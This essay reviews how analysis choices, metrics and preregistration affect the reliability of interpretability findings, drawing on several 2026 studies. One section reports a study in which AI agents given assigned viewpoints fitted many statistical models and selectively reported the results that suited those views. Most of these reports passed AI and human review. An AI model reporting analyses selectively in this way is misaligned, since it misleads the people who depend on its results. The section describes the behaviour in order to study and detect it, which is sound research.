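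Mazaheri chose layer 39 after a search on 20 examples and a head within it after a search on 25. On those 25 examples, patching the stream at layer 39 produced the predicted wrong symbol 40 percentage points more often than other wrong symbols. The difference was 36 points on 55 examples that neither search had used, so the effect at layer 39 is real. But Mazaheri notes that this result can't validate the choice of layer 39, since a different search might have picked another. When Mazaheri paired the passages differently, the layer with the largest effect varied among layers 39, 42 and 45.

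A random seed set the pairing. In a second task, 21, 19, 15 or 23 of the 42 components had significant effects, depending on the pairing, and only 14 were significant every time. Most of the components whose significance changed were individual attention heads with small effects. The choice of measure also changed the result, with the peak at layer 26 under one way of scoring how readable the language was and at layer 41 under another.

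### Scores that depend on the test

More data will eventually remove the effects of luck, but it won't make two measures agree if they measure different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this for circuit faithfulness scores. They compared seven earlier studies and found seven different ways of testing circuits.

Miller and colleagues then retested the well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They had ablated whole components outside the circuit by replacing each with an average value, and only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one or more of these settings at a time. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the scores, and ablating at every token position lowered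 them. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The original study averaged first, which gave the lower score for the name circuit.

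Some test settings have a correct choice. For example, a circuit defined as a set of connections should be tested by ablating connections. But other settings partly determine what the circuit has to explain. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar prompts keeps that information and removes only what varies between prompts, such as which name is right. The two tests can therefore require different circuits.

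Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers built from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. In an earlier evaluation, three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit. That evaluation had defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, while the methods searched by replacing them with activations from other inputs. When both used activations from other inputs, and the methods worked with individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

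### 7,561 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many such settings at once to see whether two competent analysts who used the same tool on the same model would file the same explanation. The European Union's AI Act prompted the question because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

The study again used GPT-2 Small and the name task. It combined different methods for scoring connections, ablating them, choosing contrasting prompts, measuring faithfulness and setting the circuit's size. Each combination also used one of two prompt sets and one of five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the rest, no circuit met the rule for choosing its size.

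A fixed program then wrote a short description of each circuit, giving its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The descriptions differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs of analyses. The most common description, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale would accept an explanation for filing only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agreed on it, and this one fell far short.

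The table shows how the disagreement changes with what the statement includes and which analyses are compared:

| Statement | Analyses compared | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | All | 73.2% |
| Layers and size | Same faithfulness measure | 59.4% |
| Layers only | All | 57.3% |
| Layers only | Same number of connections | 27.1% |
| Layers only | Random circuits with the same number of connections | 38.2% |

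Using the same faithfulness measure reduced disagreement more than matching any other setting in the plan, but most of the disagreement remained. The random seed made almost no difference. Circuit size, which results from the other choices, mattered most. Even when Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and considered only the layers in the statement, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed.

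The early-layer and late-layer statements may be less contradictory than Mahale believes, because they mostly describe circuits of different sizes. About 74 per cent of the sparse circuits lay mainly in late layers, and 84 per cent of the distributed ones lay mainly in early layers. An analyst who wants the few most important connections and one who wants a fuller account could name different layers and both be right. Still, a reader who sees only "the behaviour depends on early layers" would be misled.

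The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent than random ones, so they contain information about the model. Over all the analyses together, random circuits of matching sizes seemed more consistent, with 67.7 per cent of pairs differing, because large random circuits touch every component of the model and so all produce the same statement.

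The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections, and two circuits were hardly more likely to succeed on the same examples than expected from their overall accuracies. This is evidence against the circuits being interchangeable descriptions of a single mechanism.

The 73 per cent figure does not predict how often two real teams would disagree, because it gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to copy popular settings. One of the four faithfulness measures also accounted for 52 per cent of the surviving analyses, though only a quarter of the planned analyses used it. The study covers only one small model and one task. Still, the result shows that a claim to have found the circuit is incomplete until the researchers say how they looked for it and how large a circuit they wanted.

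### Layers chosen for a clear effect

Researchers rarely report how many layers they tried first, so honest disclosures are valuable. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered five models towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions when the question was about probability. They counted how often a model interrupted itself with words like "Wait, I made a mistake!", started again and improved its answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8 per cent of responses, and the other models in less than 1 per cent.

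For three of the smaller models, the team steered about 60 per cent of the way through the layers. For Gemma 2 27B, it ran every experiment at layers 22 and 34, then kept layer 22 because the behaviour was more common there. For Llama-3.3-70B, the team used a sparse autoencoder from layer 50 but steered at layer 33, about 41 per cent of the way through, because the results were better and easier to interpret. The team acknowledges that choosing layers because they gave favourable results could introduce bias.

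Choosing layers after seeing the data affects some claims more than others. It doesn't undermine the claim that the behaviour exists, since Llama produced it in roughly 185 of 4,877 responses, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Gemma 2 27B was given its better layer, which made it harder for Llama to come out ahead. The choice of layer for Llama favoured Llama, so some of its lead over the smaller models may come from the layer rather than the model.

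A later experiment left less room for choices made after seeing the data, because McKenzie and colleagues settled on layer 33 before running it. Ablating 26 SAE features reduced the share of responses with a restart by a quarter, while ablating random features did not reduce successful restarts. On 20 new prompts, ablation reduced successful restarts by 30 to 45 per cent. Like Mazaheri's unseen examples, new prompts can confirm the effect at the chosen layer but can't show what would happen at another, such as layer 50.

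### A late-layer finding that did not reproduce

DiffHeads, a method published in 2026, looks for attention heads responsible for social bias and ablates them. It scores the heads separately on responses a judge labels fair and unfair, then selects the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones. Its creators reported that these heads are concentrated in late layers.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tried to reproduce this on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The published description did not specify how to construct the vector used for scoring, so Alam tried two reasonable versions. On Qwen, the two versions gave sets of ten heads that had only two in common. Alam ran both versions on both models with two ways of labelling responses, for a total of eight analyses. In seven of them, the bias-related heads were in earlier layers than expected by chance, and in none were they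 concentrated in late layers.

The reported location of the heads did not hold under several reasonable readings of the same method. On Qwen, one version of the vector gave a significant concentration in early layers and the other gave a pattern that looked like chance, so the results do not establish that the heads are in early layers. Nor do they show that the original team chose its analysis after seeing the results, since Alam used 60 questions to identify heads, where the original used 2,516, and ran compressed versions of the models.

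The choice of control could also have changed whether ablation seemed to help. Before ablation, Qwen gave unfair answers 76 per cent of the time. Alam ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Nine of these sets left the model's output usable, and the rate of unfair answers across those nine ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. A researcher with only one random set could have made the selected heads look harmful, helpful or irrelevant, depending on which set it was. In one Llama test, ablating the selected heads seemed to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 per cent of the output was too broken to classify.

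Alam also nearly accepted a wrong explanation. In Qwen, the scores meant to identify bias correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on response length, and four further checks also suggested that the heads tracked length. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained 1 per cent of the variation in the heads' scores. The correlation had come mostly from comparing responses to different prompts, so every check that relied on that comparison had the same flaw.

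### A hundred analyses for $1.68

Researchers' time used to limit how many analyses they could try, but AI agents have largely removed that limit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

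Some agents were told that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration views. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular answer. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions on average. The gap between their estimates was 72 per cent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship with immigration, a gap about two fifths as large remained.

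The two groups began with nearly identical results. Over the ten rounds, they moved towards different kinds of model, and then each agent tended to report a result that suited its assigned view. Reviewing the reports did little to expose this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them, and most human experts found none in 78 per cent of a smaller sample. The individual analyses were mostly sound, and the bias came from which ones the agents tried and which one each reported.

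These were studies of people rather than of neural networks, but an agent could just as easily try every combination of layer, steering strength and measure. Agents also make the problem easier to detect, because software can record every analysis they run. Miao and colleagues use such records to calculate an m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data:

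m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

Unlike a p-value, which is calculated for one fixed analysis, an m-value measures how unusual a result is among those from other analyses of the same data. In the immigration study, one human team's result was more than 12 standard errors from zero but had an m-value of only 0.03. Across all the teams, 13.5 per cent of the human results fell among the most extreme 5 per cent of analyses. Building the comparison set of 4,392 analyses cost about $100.

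For an interpretability claim, the same approach would mean rerunning the experiment under many reasonable settings and reporting where the published result falls among the outcomes. That position would depend on which agents ran the analyses and what instructions they had. A low m-value doesn't prove a result is wrong, since the best analysis may be unusual. And a typical result can be wrong if most of the analyses share a flaw, as Alam's checks on response length did.

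## What has fixing predictions in advance achieved?

Preregistration limits the alternatives before anyone has seen the results, rather than comparing a result with them afterwards, as an m-value does. Clinical researchers have long had to register their trials, and the American registry that opened in 2000 now has over half a million entries. Preregistration is much newer in interpretability, but several studies published in 2026 used it, and all of them recorded failures.

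### Writing and sealing a prediction

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a template for behavioural experiments, and most of it also suits experiments on a model's internals. It asks for the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the statistical test and the rules for discarding malformed answers. It also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried while developing the experiment. An interpretability entry needs the layer, the intervention and the control as well. The team that picked layer 12 out of 32 in the sentiment example might write this:

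| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Layer 12 contributes more to the model's answer about sentiment than any other layer |
| History | We ablated all 32 layers on 1,000 reviews, and layer 12 had the largest effect |
| Intervention | Replace what layer 12 adds with its average over those 1,000 reviews |
| Measure | Average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong word, on 1,000 new reviews |
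| Control | The same ablation at each of the other 31 layers |
| Pass mark | A fall of at least 1.0 at layer 12, and at least 0.2 more than at any other layer |
| Refuted if | The fall at another layer is at least 0.2 larger than at layer 12 |
| Otherwise | Inconclusive |

The second row records the search that picked out layer 12, and the last row stops the team from deciding what a weak result means after seeing it.

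Researchers usually date such an entry by saving it in a version-control system such as Git, which gives each saved change, called a commit, a date and an identifier computed from the contents. A hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any character in the file changes, does the same job for a single file. In *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how small language models learn and then lose grammatical rules, Li and Sreedhar (2026) committed every prediction before reading the data it concerned and added later changes to the frozen document as dated sections.

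Researchers can also lock the test data. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, ran three preregistered studies of networks trained on simulated fluid flow. In two of them, the software opened the test set only for the frozen evaluation script, and only if the preregistration was committed and unmodified. Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained model beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a better one. These networks are not transformers, but the same lock would work for a set of prompts. Li and Sreedhar instead trained extra models from three new random seeds and have not looked at the results, which they are keeping for a final replication.

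Researchers can legitimately change a plan if they do so before seeing the data the change affects. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) studied interference in merged models, which researchers make by adding the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to one base model. Zhu kept the full text of every version of the plan. One version came after the first results, but it set predictions only for experiments that had not yet begun and did not change the earlier verdict.

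Earlier, workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried a stricter system, in which reviewers judged proposals before anyone knew the results. In 2023, Alex Turner and co-authors invited the public to predict their findings about a maze-solving agent before releasing them. Public predictions show how surprising a result was, which is hard to judge in hindsight, but they don't restrict which analyses the researchers can run.

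### The scores

In the fourth study, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to explain every part of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets, and set four pass marks for the explanation.

| Study | What it registered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 could not be scored |
| Zhu | 81 predictions | Of the first 14, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 were split |
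| McCann | 4 pass marks for one model | 3 passed, 1 narrowly failed |
| Modgil | 3 studies | 1 hypothesis not supported, 2 partially supported |

These counts can't be compared as success rates, because some of the predictions could hardly fail. McCann's explanation was an annotated copy of the trained model, so its weights matched the model's perfectly. Two more of McCann's pass criteria compared measured effects with predictions from a formula that must give the same values, apart from small numerical errors. McCann acknowledges this and treats as a real test only the prediction that narrowly failed, with an error of 0.000174 against a limit of 0.0001.

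Zhu's record is more informative because it gives Zhu's confidence in each prediction. Ten of the fourteen have a numerical probability, averaging 60 per cent, so about six should have held. Five did, four failed and one was split. Ten predictions are too few to judge calibration, but the probabilities show that Zhu did not register only safe predictions.

The number of passes also depends on which tests count as valid. Li and Sreedhar declared a prediction unscoreable if the intervention had damaged unrelated abilities or if a measuring instrument had failed its own checks. At one dose, a rule disappeared as they had predicted, but they did not count this as a success because two unrelated abilities had also suffered.

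### Failed predictions that became findings

Li and Sreedhar's small model learned early in training to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". It chose correctly on 94 per cent of test items after 925 steps, but on almost none by step 3,500. When trained on another set of texts, where examples of the rule were common, the model kept the rule. When Li and Sreedhar changed every supporting "she" in those texts to "he", the rule disappeared in all three runs. They had also predicted that adding examples to the first set of texts would restore the rule there, but it did not, even at three times the density that sustained the rule in the other texts. They then registered a new prediction that the same examples would work if they all appeared before the model lost the rule. This prediction also failed.

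The paper presents this asymmetry, that a rule is easy to destroy but hard to restore, as a main finding. Li and Sreedhar's ledger shows that they had predicted the opposite, though a reader could easily assume otherwise because the abstract mentions that every prediction was preregistered. The failure to restore the rule is still good evidence, since the experiment could have succeeded. But they suggested their explanation, that the rules a model keeps are determined early, only after seeing the result, so it still needs its own test.

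McCann's main finding also followed a failed test. McCann retrained the bracket model from different random starting points and checked whether the explanation of the first model applied to the others. The weights did not match, and the predicted effects of removing components correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the pass mark of 0.99. McCann then proposed that the models compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates. With a single rotation for each pair of models, a sparse autoencoder trained on one worked well on the other. This also held for nine separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-70m.

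The Pythia result is the better evidence for this idea because McCann did not base the idea on the Pythia models. The abstract describes the finding as validated through a "pre-registered four-bar operational framework", but none of the four pass marks tests the rotation hypothesis, which McCann proposed to explain why models had failed to meet those marks.

Putting a prompt inside an instruction template makes interference in a merged model's output look about 20 times smaller. Zhu expected the template to reduce the interference inside the model too, but the template increased it in all three training seeds. This suggested that the template hides interference instead of preventing it. To test this idea, Zhu registered a prediction, with 55 per cent confidence, that erasing the internal interference would change the output much more without the template than with it. The effect was 13 times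 as large without the template.

### Corrections that came after a failure

Sometimes researchers find a fault in a failed test, and the corrected result agrees with the prediction. Zhu predicted that one merged pair of tasks would generate 1.3 to 2.0 times as much internal interference as another. The measured ratio was between 1.02 and 1.15. An audit then showed that 75 to 90 per cent of the measured quantity was rounding error, and at higher precision the ratio was 1.81 to 1.90. Zhu left the prediction marked as failed, though a later account could have given only the corrected ratio and called the prediction a success. The idea behind the prediction may have more merit than this suggests, but readers can see that the correction followed a disappointing result.

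Li and Sreedhar had a similar experience with their theory of which rules survive. They predicted that the rules the model lost would have the lowest ratios of supporting to competing examples, but two surviving rules had lower ratios. They then discovered that their counting program had missed all the girls' names in the web text because of how the text was split into tokens. A simpler count gave the two lost rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1, as the theory requires. But someone who already knows which rules survived can probably find a count that separates them, so Li and Sreedhar recorded the failure and left the new count to be tested on the unread runs.

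In the last study, Modgil tried to build networks with a direction that changes the scale of the swirls in a simulated flow without changing the flow's strength. At least four of five newly trained networks had to pass, but only three did. A second rule for finding the direction also worked in three networks, though not the same three. Together the two rules found a working direction in all five, but counting either rule gives each network two chances to pass. Modgil reports the combined result as a later observation that doesn't affect the verdict.

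Another of Modgil's failed predictions shows a limit of sealed test data. Modgil predicted that a certain training penalty would make a physical quantity less prominent in a network's activations, by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the two kinds of network tested, prominence fell by only 0.149 in newly trained networks. The networks that had suggested the hypothesis would have passed on the same sealed data, with a fall of 0.262, so the hypothesis had partly fitted the quirks of those training runs. Most interpretability studies examine one trained copy of a model, so sealed prompts alone can't show whether a finding depends on the quirks of that copy.

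A dated plan helps only if researchers record every change to it. McCann first planned to predict the effect of removing each component with a quick gradient-based approximation. Across five versions of the bracket model, the approximation's correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced it with the formula that must match the measurements, and the explanation passed with a score of 0.9996. McCann explains this change clearly, but elsewhere lists a different change, to the training method, as the project's only deviation. McCann also tested a different kind of explanation from the one planned and used a tenth of the planned samples. A single list of amendments would have made the effect of these changes much easier to see.

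### Objections

A private repository is less reliable than an independent registry because its owner can rewrite the dates, or keep several plans and publish only the one that worked. Modgil's lock has the same weakness, since the person it restrained could also unlock it. These measures protect mainly against mistakes and self-deception. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends an outside registry. A team that wants to keep its plan secret could deposit only a hash of it.

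Even an outside registry can't prove that a team hasn't already run the experiment, which may take only minutes on a public model. The template asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but they can lie. A better safeguard in interpretability is for someone else to write the test prompts, or train a new copy of the model, after the team registers its plan. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor. Retraining a frontier model to check a claim about one layer isn't practical, but a team could register predictions about such a model before its release.

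Researchers can also set a pass mark that is too low, or predict something they have nearly seen already, as the sign-error team did when it predicted that Phi-4 would resist steering. One safeguard is to apply the same rule to a control. In Modgil's first study, a network trained to predict fluid flow had to beat an untrained one on three of five quantities, one of which had to be the share of the area dominated by swirling. It failed because it beat the untrained network on three quantities but not on that one. Without that requirement, it would have earned partial support, but so would two controls, one trained on physically meaningless motion and one that never saw motion.

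The worry that preregistration will hamper exploration seems weaker, because all four studies explored freely and labelled at least some of that work as exploratory. The finding in Modgil's title is exploratory. A direction predicted the scale of the swirls almost perfectly, yet pushing the activations along it barely changed the output. But preregistration may force researchers to report an analysis they now know is poor, as Li and Sreedhar did with their faulty count.

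Other critics doubt that it matters when a plan was made. Rubin, whose apple example appeared earlier, argues that readers can judge a hypothesis by the work that preceded it. Many computer scientists would add that published code lets anyone check a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that code for the final experiment doesn't reveal the versions that came before it. The paper illustrates the danger with 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates. Depending on the version, models seemed to be swayed as people are, in the opposite direction, or not at all.

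The critics have a point when researchers publish the full range of results. If readers can see all 2,430, it hardly matters which one the researchers would have named in advance. Preregistration is most valuable when the full range is impractical to run or nobody has run it. Even then, it can't rule out a rival explanation that leads to the same prediction.

### Other ways to catch the same errors

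Blinding keeps investigators from favouring the answer they hope for. Auditing games already rely on it. Researchers could also use it for ordinary claims by giving an analyst activations from a trained network and a randomized copy without saying which is which. But blinded analysts can still try many analyses and report only the best, so blinding doesn't replace a record of every analysis they ran.

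Independent replication can expose problems that neither blinding nor preregistration would. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how networks learn a type of algebra. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Each team could have preregistered its own experiments and had its predictions confirmed, because the teams disagreed about which experiments to run.

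Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative review to make such checks more common. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, including results too small for a paper. They would also debate guidelines, such as whether every claim about a circuit needs a particular test. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn readers if one of these proved false. Much of this discussion already happens on forums, chat servers and social media, where newcomers rarely find it and posts can disappear.

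Researchers may not use the platform because checking other people's work brings little reward. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers, as records of contributed code do for programmers. The platform does not yet have an established community of users, so nobody knows whether this would work. Even a busy platform would mostly find errors after publication, and it could not recover failed analyses that a team never posted. It would work best alongside preregistration, with each plan linked to the claims that depend on it.

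### Do preregistered findings hold up better?

Nobody has shown that fixing predictions in advance improves interpretability research. Evidence from psychology is encouraging, because preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of preregistering riskier hypotheses. The more direct measure is how often other researchers can replicate a finding. In one large replication project in psychology, 97 per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with only 36 per cent of the replications.

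Interpretability researchers could run a similar project at much lower cost. Replication teams would test preregistered and ordinary findings on similar topics, without being told which were which, using new prompts and, where possible, newly trained models. They would record how many findings held up and how much the effects shrank. If 70 per cent of the preregistered findings and 50 per cent of the others held up, the project would need nearly 100 findings of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

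Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so a difference between preregistered studies and others could be due to the researchers rather than preregistration. To address this, a funder or conference could randomly choose which of the projects it supports must preregister. It should track every project, including unpublished ones, because preregistration might otherwise seem to improve findings just by discouraging people from publishing weak ones.

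Li and Sreedhar have registered two predictions about training runs whose results they have not yet read, and they will score each prediction once. This small early test can show whether one study's findings hold under new random seeds. Only a comparison with studies that were not preregistered can show whether preregistration made those findings more likely to hold.
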